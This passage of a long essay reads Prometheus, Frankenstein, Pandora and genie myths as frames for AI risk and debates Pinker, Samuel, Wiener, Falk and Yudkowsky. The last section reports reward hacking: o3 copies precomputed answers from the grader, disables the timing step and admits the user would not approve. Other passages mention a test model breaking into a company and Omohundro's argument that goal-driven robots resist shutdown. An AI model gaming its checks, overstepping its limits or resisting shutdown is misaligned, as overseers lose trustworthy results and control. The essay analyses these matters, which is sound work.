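This is an awkward inheritance for a venture capitalist who traces many of the ideas he opposes to Communism. But readers decide whom the myth's rebel and tyrant represent, and he can still claim it if Zeus stands for the state. His list of enemies, which includes statism, bureaucracy and central planning, suggests that he would read it that way, whereas Marx would have seen the investor as Zeus.

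One line of the manifesto puts Andreessen on the side of Zeus rather than Prometheus. "We are the apex predator; the lightning works for us", he writes. In *Prometheus Bound*, Zeus controls the lightning and uses it in the last scene to hurl Prometheus under the earth.

### The modern Prometheus

Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein; or, The Modern Prometheus* in 1818. Her subtitle draws on another version of the myth, mentioned by Ovid, in which Prometheus moulds the first human beings out of earth and water. Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature from dead matter, is horrified by it and runs away. The creature, alone and hated, kills several of the people Victor loves. Readers still dispute whether Victor's fault was making the creature or abandoning it.

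Andreessen summarises *Frankenstein* as a story about a technology for eternal life that rises up to destroy us, but the creature takes revenge on one man's family and friends, not on mankind. Andreessen is right, though, that Shelley's Prometheus makes something with a will, which fire lacks, so anyone who wants to use the myth to warn about machines that act for themselves needs her version, not Hesiod's. The novel's treatment of fire is also more balanced than he allows. The creature finds a fire that some beggars left burning in a wood, enjoys its warmth, thrusts a hand into the embers and cries out in pain. He thinks it strange that the same cause should have such opposite effects, and then works out how to keep the fire going and cook with it.

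The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas saw danger in the release of Prometheus, which Percy Shelley's play had celebrated. *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, opens with a Prometheus who is finally unbound, to whom science gives powers never known before and the economy a restless drive. Jonas argues that this Prometheus needs an ethics that will make him restrain himself, so that his power does not become a disaster for mankind.

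Hans Jonas argues that older moral rules dealt with neighbours and with consequences that people lived to see, while modern technology affects the whole planet and people who are not yet born. Evolution works in small steps and so can tolerate mistakes, but technology takes large steps quickly, and each step makes the next harder to avoid. He concludes that when the survival of mankind is at stake, people should give a forecast of doom more weight than a forecast of bliss. In his view, a person may gamble with what is his own, and may sometimes have to gamble with what belongs to others, but nobody may gamble with the existence of mankind.

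So Jonas would reject the calculation about 60 million deaths. Andreessen weighs the lives that AI might save against a risk he thinks is nil, and Jonas would refuse the bet even if it were favourable on average. His rule is clear when one option risks everything and the other risks nothing, but it gives little guidance when both are dangerous, for example if the AI that people declined to build would have stopped a pandemic that kills most of them. Jonas also struggled with who should impose the limits. He wanted them to be voluntary, but he doubted that democracies could ask for sacrifices on behalf of people who have no vote yet, and he considered, without much comfort, whether authoritarian governments would be better at it. Such a government would decide which technologies people may have, as Zeus did with fire.

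Günther Anders, who like Jonas had studied with Martin Heidegger, thought Prometheus had won too completely and now felt like a court dwarf among his own machines. The first volume of his *The Obsolescence of the Human*, from 1956, begins with an essay on "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel before the humiliatingly high quality of the things they have made. In 1942, while in exile in California, Anders visited an exhibition of new machines with a friend, who fell silent, lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that the friend was ashamed to bring such clumsy old tools as his hands among such perfect machines. He thought people were most ashamed of having been born and not manufactured.

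The idea suits AI better than it suited the machinery of 1942, which could not write letters. A translator who apologises for needing a day, or a student who thinks her own sentences look shabby beside a chatbot's, feels something like what the friend felt. The feeling does not show that the machine is better, because an exhibition displays machines at their best, and so does a fluent paragraph, which may be wrong.

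Shame matters for control because people who are ashamed of their own judgement will hesitate to overrule a machine. Anders tells a story about the Korean War, possibly embroidered, in which the authorities took a decision about escalation away from General MacArthur and gave it to a computer. Fortunately, the computer advised against escalation, but Anders thought that handing over the decision was humiliating in itself. The off-switch game assumes a person who knows what the machine's plan is worth and says so. Someone with Promethean shame might know the plan is bad and still fail to intervene.

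Anders also described a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel. We can kill a hundred thousand people with one bomb, but we can mourn only a few. The gap runs the other way for utopians, who imagine more than they can produce. Anders's idea explains recklessness differently from the Faust story. Marlowe's Faustus hears what hell is like and signs the pact anyway, whereas the engineers in Anders's account may know how many people could die but be unable to feel what that means.

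### The brother who took the gift

Adrienne Mayor, a historian of science at Stanford who wrote *Gods and Robots* (2018), draws a similar contrast between the born and the made from ancient myths. According to Stanford News' *Stanford researcher examines earliest concepts of artificial intelligence, robots in ancient myths*, historians usually trace the idea of automata to the Middle Ages, but Mayor finds artificial, lifelike beings in stories from about 2,700 years ago. On Sean Carroll's podcast (transcript at Preposterous Universe), she calls these myths something like ancient thought experiments about beings "made, not born", including Pandora and Talos, the bronze giant who guarded Crete.

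Mayor reads Pandora as a product, with a maker, added features and a purpose that Zeus does not disclose. *Our fascination with robots goes all the way back to antiquity*, a Science News review of Mayor's book, describes her as an artificial maiden "programmed to unleash disasters on humankind". In this reading, the story is mainly a warning about a manufactured being and only secondarily the familiar image of something nobody can undo.

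The reading also makes the two brothers more important than the theft. The name Prometheus traditionally means foresight, and Epimetheus means something like afterthought. Prometheus considers who sent a gift and refuses any from Zeus, while Epimetheus considers the gift itself. Mayor asks in her book whether people who have warned about AI, such as Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, are the Prometheans of our time. Musk also founded an AI company, so he now seems to resemble both brothers.

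This version is useful because it puts the decision with the receiver. Most people will never build a frontier model, but hospitals, schools and ministries have to decide whether to accept one. Epimetheus forgot to ask who made the gift, what they wanted from it, and what it could do that they had not mentioned, and these are the right questions for a buyer. Asking them requires a willingness to disappoint a persuasive seller, but no engineering skill.

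"Programmed" is a modern word, however, and it makes the myth seem to fit AI more closely than it does. Hesiod's Pandora is the first woman, and in *Theogony* he makes her the ancestor of all women, whom he regards as a plague on men. His complaint was about wives, which is a reason not to credit him with a theory of machines, though a reader can use his plot without sharing his opinion of women. Zeus also meant to do harm, and Prometheus had warned his brother Epimetheus of this, whereas an AI company usually wants its customers to do well enough to renew their contracts. A buyer who looks only for hostile sellers will miss the more common case, in which a well-meaning seller does not know what harm its product can do.

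### What Prometheus could not steal

The version in Plato's *Protagoras* has the most direct lesson for governments. In it, people have fire and crafts but lack respect and justice, and they wrong one another until their cities break up. Another craft would only have given them a better means of hurting each other. Their trouble isn't a material problem, so it falls outside Andreessen's claim that more technology can solve any material problem.

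Zeus lets humans keep the fire and belatedly gives them the respect and right they lacked. A government that took the story as a guide would let people keep the skill and try to shorten the delay before law governs its use. Zeus also refused to leave respect and right to specialists, and the ethics teams inside AI companies are specialists. His answer suggests rules that apply to everyone, courts that ordinary people can use, and enough public understanding for people to notice when they have been wronged.

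Andreessen has a good reply, which is that we already have laws, the equivalent of Zeus's gift of respect and right. Hacking into the Pentagon, robbing a bank and making a bioweapon are all crimes, whatever tools the criminal uses, and legislators can ban new bad uses. This reply works well when a person uses AI to commit a crime, but less well when an AI agent does something its operator neither ordered nor expected, as OpenAI's model did in its hacking test of July 2026. Hacking laws, such as the main American one, generally punish people who gain access intentionally. Zeus's penalty for anyone who cannot share in respect and right is death, and it is hard to see an equivalent for software that exists in many copies. Making the developer liable is probably as close as the law can get.

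In *Which AI myth will we embrace?*, Richard Sherwin, an emeritus professor of law, notes that the Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah is among those trying to give the company's models a moral education, but he thinks this comes rather late. He argues that Anthropic should have trained its engineers in wisdom first, and that morality added afterwards is "mere window dressing" on a product sold as cheap mental labour. In Plato's version of the Prometheus myth, Zeus also gave humans morality after they had acquired technical skill, and it worked. Sherwin's point about the product is stronger, because Zeus was not selling anything. Sherwin suggests independent fact-finding commissions with direct knowledge of particular models, universal monitoring, and minimum safety standards that bind every country. These measures would let states take on the role Zeus plays in the myth.

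### Names on the products

AI companies have drawn on the same stock of stories, though seldom with much explanation. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to a footnote, "Mythos" comes from the Ancient Greek for "utterance" or "narrative" and refers to the stories through which civilisations made sense of the world. In June the company released Claude Fable 5. Spokes Wiki's *Claude Fable 5*, a secondary source, quotes Anthropic as glossing "fable" as "that which is told" and relating it to mythos. The names Fable and Mythos mark a difference in access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but that Fable 5 passes certain risky questions, for instance about hacking or biology, to a less capable one.

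In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man*, the writer and investor Om Malik (2026) thinks the name Mythos is revealing. The Greeks contrasted *mythos*, an account that a community receives, with *logos*, an argument that people can check. Malik argues that Anthropic, a company founded to tell the truth about AI, has named its strongest model after the kind of claim that nobody verifies. He compares this to Augustus having Virgil's *Aeneid* published against the poet's dying wish because it made Roman power look like destiny. One of Malik's readers offered a simpler explanation, that Mythos is the next size up from Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the names of Anthropic's earlier models.

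The reader is probably right about the name, and the footnote fits either view. People can test Malik's larger charge, that the proof behind the claims would not survive scrutiny. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, and it described a few that the maintainers had since repaired, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The claims about repaired flaws belong to *logos*, since an outside expert can read the old code. For many others, the company published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that commits it to details it will reveal after a repair. In April, readers had to take those claims on trust until the company revealed the details.

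Google DeepMind's Genie generates interactive worlds. Judging by the title of the 2024 paper that introduced it, "Genie: Generative Interactive Environments", the name is mainly an abbreviation, though making worlds also sounds like granting a wish. Meta's Prometheus is a cluster of data centres in Ohio. Mark Zuckerberg announced it in July 2025 together with a larger cluster in Louisiana called Hyperion, after another Titan, and gave no reason for either name.

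Fortune (2025), citing The New York Times, reported that Jeff Bezos had become co-chief executive of a new AI company called Project Prometheus, alongside Vik Bajaj, a former Google executive. Built In's *Inside Project Prometheus* describes a secretive firm that wants to bring AI into factories, with aerospace and chips among its targets. The company does not seem to have explained its name publicly, but the name suits the work, since in Plato's version Prometheus steals fire, and the skill to use it, from the workshop of Hephaestus and Athena. These names show that the people who choose them consider a comparison to Prometheus flattering, but not that they hold a particular philosophy.

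### How far AI is like fire

Andreessen thinks AI, like fire, has no goals, so for him the comparison holds. But a fire without goals can still destroy a city, and the history of fire does not support leaving a technology to its users. After the Great Fire of 1666, Parliament required Londoners to rebuild in brick or stone. People later added fire brigades, insurance, alarms and exits. An opponent of the precautionary principle can fairly say that people did not ban fire until it was safe, but they did regulate it, and they wrote many of the rules after a disaster.

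The comparison with fire is weakest for AI agents. Fire that escapes the hearth spreads wherever there is fuel, but when OpenAI's model left its test, it went where it predicted the answers would be. Whether or not that counts as having a goal, walls are a poorer defence against an agent than against fire, because an agent can search for a way out.

Prometheus also gave his fire away. *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in Caltech's student newspaper, the California Tech, calls AI the Promethean fire of today and says it is neutral until it finds "a collective intention". It also asks who owns the companies. That question never arises about fire in the myth, because once people had fire they could light one torch from another. The AI models that come closest to this are those whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make the model work. Most of the strongest models stay on their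 owners' computers, and customers pay to use them.

Andreessen answers that owners will sell to as many people as possible "precisely because they are greedy", since that is how they profit most. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of the value it produces, with the rest going to everyone else. The estimate covers past innovation in the American economy as a whole, so we cannot infer from it what a few companies will keep if they control something that other firms cannot do without. It also leaves out the losses of people who never bought the product.

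Anthropic's handling of Mythos supports both sides. In April the company offered Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than forty other organisations. After a period of free credits, the price would be $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. At those prices, a job that read two million tokens of code and wrote 400,000 would cost $100, which is cheap compared with hiring a security consultant. Two months later anyone could buy Fable 5, so the technology did spread quickly, as Andreessen predicts. But according to a notice on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company suspended access to both models on 12 June, three days after the launch. A company that can choose who uses its models and shut them off remotely is closer to the position of Zeus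 than to that of Prometheus, though even Zeus could not have shut off fire once it had left heaven.

Prometheus stole from the gods to give to people, but AI builders have been accused of stealing from people. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already held that training a model on books the company had lawfully bought was fair use, so the settlement does not show that training is stealing.

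The last difference is that Prometheus suffered for his gift, which is the best evidence that he gave it sincerely. Andreessen's firm invests in AI and hopes to profit. That does not refute him, and by his own account it should not matter, because he quotes Adam Smith's point that the butcher and the baker feed us out of self-interest. But that argument does not require a benefactor who suffers, as Prometheus did. Malik and Andreessen agree on little, but both are suspicious of builders who present themselves as troubled by their own power. Malik quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, telling a television interviewer that no one elected him, and says such admissions are easy to make. Andreessen repeats John von Neumann's remark about Oppenheimer, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin, and advises readers to watch what the builders do.

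By that standard, keeping Mythos Preview off general sale counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, because it lost the company customers in the short run. It may also have been excellent advertising, as Malik suspects. Anthropic's stated reason, a sensible one, was that defenders needed time to repair their software before attackers had similar tools. But the restriction gives the power first to large organisations, while the company discusses the model's abilities with the American government. Prometheus did roughly the reverse. He taught his crafts to everyone and withheld only the secret of how Zeus might fall, which he kept from Zeus, the ruler.

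## The view that the stories describe human fears rather than machines

Andreessen and Postrel disagree about what the story of Prometheus means, but both treat it as a serious comment on technology. Arthur Samuel thought talk of genies only showed a misunderstanding of computers. Samuel, a researcher at IBM, wrote the checkers program that Wiener used as his example of a machine that learns, and he answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passage reprinted on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic, has no will and, apart from occasional malfunctions, puts out nothing that people have not put in.

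Samuel held that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions", which the machine derives from them by rules the programmer wrote. He argued that anyone who thought otherwise had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

### What people put in

Wiener had already dealt with this argument. His article begins by rejecting the common saying that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, because people took it to mean that a machine must always stay under its maker's control. His counterexample was the checkers program, which scored each possible move by adding up such things as pieces gained and freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight. Between games it went through the record and searched for the weights that fitted best with winning.

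Suppose a game-playing program began by counting a captured piece as 5 and an extra available move as 1, and then lost many games in which it had more pieces but could hardly move. It would raise the weight on available moves and play differently the next day, although nobody had changed its code. Wiener granted that the list of factors was fixed, but he still thought that a program which reweighted its own strategy, and could beat its programmer after a day or so of play, had escaped its maker's complete control.

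Samuel did not deny the defeats. Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports that the program was by then beating him consistently. Samuel insisted that it knew nothing a person could not know. It won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Samuel concluded that the machine was not superior to people in any general sense, whereas Wiener concluded from the same facts that people might not keep up with it.

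According to Burck, Samuel expected computers to modify their own rules, program one another and design more powerful successors. But he thought somebody would have to show them how to do each of these things, and would first have to understand it better than anyone did at the time. He was therefore confident that people would stay on top.

He admitted one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people. Some researchers were already building devices with adjustable connections, such as Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which learned to recognise letters by strengthening the connections that led to right answers. Samuel thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added that the parts would cost more than a quintillion dollars, at five cents a cell and a cent a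 connection, but his own figures don't support this. Ten billion cells with a hundred connections each would cost about $10.5 billion, and even ten thousand connections per cell would bring the total to only about a trillion.

The exception has become the normal case, since today's language models owe more to the Perceptron than to a list of hand-written instructions. Developers choose the data, the training goal and the learning procedure, and the procedure then adjusts billions of numbers. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows, and researchers can explain only some of them. Samuel was therefore wrong, at least in the sense he meant, that a machine can do nothing until somebody has shown it how to proceed. He was also wrong that the understanding has to come first.

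Samuel was right that machines do not work by magic. A model's behavior comes from the text people wrote, the goals they set, the training they ran and the instructions they gave. But people may now not know what they have put in. Samuel also said that people's control over an artificial brain would grow only as far as their understanding of it did. If he was right, people who have built one without understanding it have limited control over it.

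His "subsidiary intentions" also cover more than he seems to have noticed. Soares's broom blocks the stop button to make a full cauldron more likely, which is clearly a subsidiary intention. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the journal *AI & Society*, quotes the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro making the same point about a chess-playing robot. He wrote in 2008 that, without special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off and try to copy itself into other machines. These behaviours follow from having any goal, so nobody has to program them in.

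Samuel had not softened his criticism of Wiener by March 1981, when he sent the mathematician P. R. Masani comments on a 1952 paper by Wiener. Samuel (1981) accuses the later Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and says that Wiener's followers blame the computer "for man's failings". But he approved of the 1952 paper, in which Wiener held that the dangers of machines were those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form.

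Wiener had not really abandoned that view in his later years. When an interviewer asked him in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether machines might get the upper hand, he said that there was definitely a danger and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness". Samuel and Wiener both blamed people, which reassured Samuel but not Wiener, who had a lower opinion of people's diligence.

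### A genre of alarm

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the most developed version of the sceptical view in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay from a 2019 collection about Wiener's legacy. Pinker admires most of Wiener's work but places his warnings about machines in a genre he calls tech prophecy, in which writers threaten people with catastrophe as punishment for the decadence of their age. He traces the genre to the Romantics' hatred of factories and perhaps further back, to Prometheus, Pandora and Faust.

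In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned his graduate class, which included Pinker, not to work on speech recognition, because he thought its only conceivable use was government surveillance. Pinker thinks this prediction and others like it failed because people considered the technology but forgot the laws, habits and institutions of the society around it. Rates of death from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers kept learning from the accidents.

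Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* argues more simply, from history. Samuel Butler warned in the 1860s that machines would come to rule over people, and Wiener repeated the warning a century later. Neither prediction came true, and experts are now giving the same warning.

A record of false alarms is evidence only if it is compiled fairly. The editor's introduction to Pinker's essay lists Pandora, Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein, the population bomb, resource depletion, HAL (the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*), suitcase nuclear bombs, the Y2K bug and a plague of tiny self-copying robots. Five of these ten are fictional, so they are not failed predictions. The Y2K warning looked false partly because it led programmers to spend years repairing dates beforehand. The list also leaves out asbestos and leaded petrol, where the people who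 raised the alarm were right for decades before governments listened.

Pinker's main argument is that people who expect a superior AI to enslave us confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Humans have both intelligence and a desire for dominance because our intelligence evolved among rivals competing for mates and resources. Machines designed by engineers did not evolve this way, so he sees no reason to expect them to want dominance.

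This seems to me the soundest part of his essay in one important respect, because it refutes the common argument that machines cleverer than us will treat us as we have treated animals. A chess program can beat every living grandmaster without having any desire for power over them.

### Machines that want nothing

In a 2025 paper in *AI & Society*, Niels Wilde distinguishes two strands in the Western "machine-takeover imaginary", one of revolt and one of genie logic. Pinker's point about dominance applies to the first but not the second, because the apprentice's broom has no desire to rule the house. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* quotes William James's 1879 line that a railway engine will run "through an open drawbridge as cheerfully as to any other destination", which describes a danger without attributing ambition to the engine.

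Modern fears about AI may not fit Pinker's diagnosis. The New Statesman (2024) argues that every society's monsters show what it is anxious about, and that vampires stood for sexuality and zombies for runaway appetite. But the AI monsters people now imagine have no desires and mostly follow "a single abstract principle" to its end. If this is projection, it draws on people's experience of offices and systems where everyone follows the procedure and the result is absurd.

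*Lemoine Syndrome*, a short blog post, also attributes the fear to projection. It is presumably named after Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. The post argues that people are so used to reading other minds that they imagine a machine "wanting" not to be unplugged. Yet it grants that an algorithm can run amok while following its users' orders, and Wiener's argument requires only that.

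OpenAI's hacking test of July 2026 fits this view quite well. The model showed no sign of trying to rule anyone, as Pinker would have predicted, but it still broke into a company. Pinker's 2019 remark that no program had "made a move toward taking over the lab" remains true if he meant a coup, but the break-in makes it much less reassuring.

His argument from ancestry may also have weakened. A machine built only to fulfil its designer's goal inherits nothing from primates, but language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including stories about rebellious machines. Experiments are needed to find out whether they pick up habits from that writing.

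Pinker separately rejects genie-like scenarios about AI, such as one in which a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town because nobody mentioned the people living there. He calls these scenarios self-refuting. They assume that humans could build an all-powerful machine but would be foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also assume that the machine could work out how to rewire brains but would misunderstand its instructions. He argues that intelligence includes interpreting what a speaker intends and balancing conflicting goals, so an engineer could not build an intelligent machine and forget to include these abilities.

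The second half of Pinker's argument conflicts with his own distinction between intelligence and wanting. As Yudkowsky's 2024 note suggests, the dam's controller could know exactly what its owners meant and have no reason to act on it. Pinker could reply that developers now train machines to follow instructions as people mean them, so the machines acquire the understanding and the motive together. That is a reasonable hope, and tests of real systems can show how often it comes true.

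The first half is stronger, since nobody sensible would connect an untested machine to a dam. But the people who build a system are often not the people who give it control, and the second group may test it very little. Pinker's accident figures also come from accidents that left plenty of people alive to learn from them. Most AI failures are like that, so his optimism about them is well supported. The figures do not support optimism about a failure so large that nobody can correct it afterwards.

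### Stupid servants

Michael Falk, a literary scholar, thinks the stories also do harm by making AI seem more impressive than it is. In *Artificial Stupidity* (2020), he coins the term "Frankenstein Syndrome" for the fear that AI will become superhuman and escape control. He says that certain companies and intellectuals gain from stoking this fear because it makes their machines sound cleverer than they are. In *'Artificial intelligence' myths have existed for centuries* (2025), he suggests that investors may be so willing to believe in AI partly because it calls up the myth of Prometheus, who gave humans some of the gods' creative power. He calls the technology mythical but does not mean that it is a lie.

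His best historical case is Jacques de Vaucanson, an eighteenth-century maker of automata whom Voltaire called a rival of Prometheus. Vaucanson built a mechanical piper with working lips and lungs, and had to make discoveries in acoustics to do it. He also built a duck that appeared to digest its food but released pellets he had hidden inside. He claimed he could make a complete living body, and won Louis XV's support for a model of the circulation. There is no evidence that he ever finished a body, but his admirers had some grounds for expecting more because the piper was genuine.

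Falk suggests that myth and money may be linked but doesn't measure the link. It probably explains some of the enthusiasm in an investment boom. It explains less about a company that pays for a model to search its code and gets a list of flaws its engineers can check. His description of AI products as "merely statistical data-crunchers" doesn't settle much either, since Samuel's winning program could be described the same way.

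The more useful part of Falk's work is a different set of stories. He borrows Kant's distinction between lacking the concepts a situation calls for, which learning can cure, and having the concepts but misapplying them, which he calls stupidity of judgement. His example is GoogLeNet, a 2014 image-recognition system. The right answer was among its top five guesses for 93% of 150,000 new pictures, but it sorted everything into the same 1,000 categories and would confidently pick one even for a picture that fit none of them.

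Falk finds this kind of stupidity in stories written long before computers. In Spenser's *The Faerie Queene* the knight of justice, Artegall, has an iron servant called Talus, who thrashes lawbreakers with a flail and obeys perfectly and without mercy. Early on, Artegall pities a woman they have captured but lets Talus cut off her hands and feet, and he sends Talus to deal with people he finds distasteful. Later Artegall has to stop Talus from wiping out a whole population, but in the end he lets him loose on the realm without supervision. In Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* a professor has forty boys crank handles on a frame of words to produce books "without the least Assistance from Genius or Study". He wants five hundred of these machines, which Falk reckons would need 20,000 people to operate. In a story by E. T. A. Hoffmann, a student falls in love with a clockwork woman because she listens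 to him for hours without yawning.

Some of Falk's machines do no damage. In *Tristram Shandy*, Uncle Toby cannot make anyone understand a siege he fought in until he gets a map, and he later turns a bowling green into a model battlefield. The map helps people think, though it has no understanding of its own.

Falk meant these stories as a cure for the fear of losing control, and Talus has no will to escape. But he is also very much like the apprentice's broom with a weapon. Spenser adds a change in the master, who becomes lazier and crueller because he no longer has to watch. This is the intellectual laziness Wiener warned of, and Spenser's story illustrates it better than the broom or the genie does. GoogLeNet is now obsolete, and newer systems can do far more than sort pictures. Falk, following Kant, would say that greater knowledge only gives stupidity of judgement more scope.

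### What the age of a fear can show

An Asia Times article is headlined *AGI dread owes more to sci-fi than real machine learning*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that matches or surpasses people across the board. Even if the dread does come mostly from science fiction, that doesn't tell us whether what people dread will happen. A woman who fears dogs because one bit her as a child may still be right that the dog in front of her is dangerous.

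The origin of a belief matters when the belief is offered as evidence. If a machine has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and people would raise the alarm either way because they are fond of such stories, their alarm is not evidence and the estimate should stay at 10%. If they would raise the alarm 90% of the time when the danger was real and 60% of the time when it wasn't, their alarm should increase the estimate to about 14%. A sceptic who shows that people have always told these stories therefore has a good reason to discount the general unease, but no reason to lower the original estimate.

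The same test applies to hope. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) pairs people's hopes for intelligent machines with their fears. The hope that AI will give us power over others goes with the fear that it will turn on us, and the hope that it will satisfy our desires goes with the fear that people will become redundant to one another. Someone who dismisses the fears because they are old would also have to dismiss the matching hopes and Falk's investors.

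Old stories are rarely the only source of fears about machines. Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004) describes the conditions in which Wiener wrote. American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, and the stockpiles of hydrogen bombs were growing. Wiener's own science had come partly out of wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. He had reason to worry about fast machines connected to weapons even without Goethe's story.

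An old story gives us a reason to check whether it has replaced evidence. HIIG's *The relevance of culture in the age of AI* applies the critic Roland Barthes's idea that when something becomes a myth, we forget how people made it. When people talk about an AI demon, they tend to stop asking who trained the AI and for what purpose.

*Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* describes how Facebook researchers built chatbots to negotiate with people. The bots' messages drifted away from ordinary English, so the researchers adjusted the reward to keep them grammatical. In 2017 newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down some AI agents after they invented a secret language and baffled their creators. The newspapers presented a minor error in specifying a goal as a revolt, though the researchers corrected it much as someone might reword a wish to a genie.

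## Do today's AI systems misread what people ask for?

Pinker expected an intelligent machine to work out what its owners meant, and today's language models usually do so with ordinary requests. If someone asks how to get his mother out of a burning building, a chatbot will tell him to call the fire brigade, whereas a literal genie might blow her out by exploding the gas main. The literal genie is therefore a poor model of a chatbot. But a system can also understand a request and do something else, or carry it out and overstep a limit that nobody mentioned, and there is a good deal of evidence of both from 2025 and 2026.

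### What the parable claimed

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett wrote that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should admit that their problem looks easier than they once thought. He says they expected it to be hard to specify a function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is, roughly as an ordinary person would judge it. He thinks GPT-4, the leading model of the time, came close to being such a function. He warns at the start that he is not accusing anyone at MIRI of having doubted that machines would understand us, though readers often take the dispute to be about that.

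A machine could understand human values but lie about them or say nothing, so nobody could use its understanding. GPT-4 answered ethical questions about as sensibly as an average person, and it mostly did what people intended. Barnett concluded that developers could soon ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the missing function. They would still have to make an AI care about those answers, but he thought MIRI had presented both jobs as hard and that the first was nearly done. He quotes a MIRI member admitting that they had not expected AI to handle language this well so early.

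Yudkowsky made his side of the argument more precise in a 2024 comment. He supposes that a description of what people want takes 13,333 bits, or that many yes-or-no answers. The number is illustrative, and he would treat anything between a hundred and a billion bits as the same problem. He says that in the parable of the Outcome Pump he claims only that this much information has to get into a machine's preferences, which determine what it steers towards. He distinguishes this from getting the information into the machine's knowledge, as he also does in his note at the top of the essay. He allows that loading the preferences might be as easy as having people type in the answers, which would take about 37 hours at ten seconds each.

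The 2007 text supports Yudkowsky on understanding, since a mindless pump cannot misinterpret anybody. But it is less neutral about difficulty than his comment suggests. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes the wish growing into a giant table of verdicts on every possible course of events. It compares patching the wish to teaching a computer arithmetic one sum at a time, and it calls the attempt to write safe wishes futile. A reader could fairly conclude that putting human judgement into a usable form was a large part of the problem. That part has turned out much easier, because models picked up most of the verdicts from text and nobody had to write them down. So Barnett seems right that the parable made this job look harder than it was, but Yudkowsky is right that a model can learn human judgement without acting on it.

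One reply to Yudkowsky argued that models both understand instructions and carry them out. It asked what he would accept as evidence against his view, such as a model that could do many remote jobs, pursue goals for months, follow instructions as people meant them and let people shut it down. Barnett predicted that AIs of the near future would not fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or at any functionally similar task. People can now check these claims against how AI systems behave.

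### Shortcuts that the model can recognise

Reward hacking is when an AI system scores well on its measure of success in a way its designers did not intend. In one older case, a program playing a boat-racing game circled to collect bonuses and never finished the race. In another, a system trained to detect pneumonia in chest scans relied partly on signs of which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more cases. Older systems like these could not recognize what their designers wanted, since they had no concept of a race or a disease. The genie who grants wishes literally is a fairly good comparison for them.

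METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a different kind of case, in which METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a very fast program for a graphics chip. The program searched the running test for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan kept to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

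Better wording should help if the trouble is a badly worded wish, but on one task METR tested, none of the sentences it added to the instructions came near to stopping o3 from planning shortcuts. METR ran each version of the instructions 20 times and counted how often o3's first response planned a shortcut. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a survey published by MIRI, reprints the results. The count was 16 with the original instructions, 16 with a request not to cheat, and 14 with a request not to "reward hack". It was also 14 when METR wrote that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease and asked for no shortcuts. It rose to 19 when METR asked for methods that the task's designer probably intended. With so few runs, most of these differences could easily be chance.

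This is good evidence of the gap between knowing and wanting that Yudkowsky had in mind, though it has weak points. An answer given afterwards shows that o3 could recognise a shortcut, but not that it considered the matter while writing the code. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its shortcuts did fit the user's intent. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included a written rationale, which Thaman takes as a sign that models often present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. METR similarly suggests that models may treat its tests as a game in which unconventional solutions count. Other records are harder to explain this way. One OpenAI model, stuck during training on a test that kept timing out, worked out how to skip the computation and then wrote "Let's hack."

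The rate of reward hacking also varies widely with the setting. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of tasks, and in every run on one task from another set. In the second set the model could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to exploit and may have prompted the model to try. People who took the same tests for money also had a reason to cheat. METR knows of only one who did so in the same way, though people have simpler methods, such as starting the clock late.

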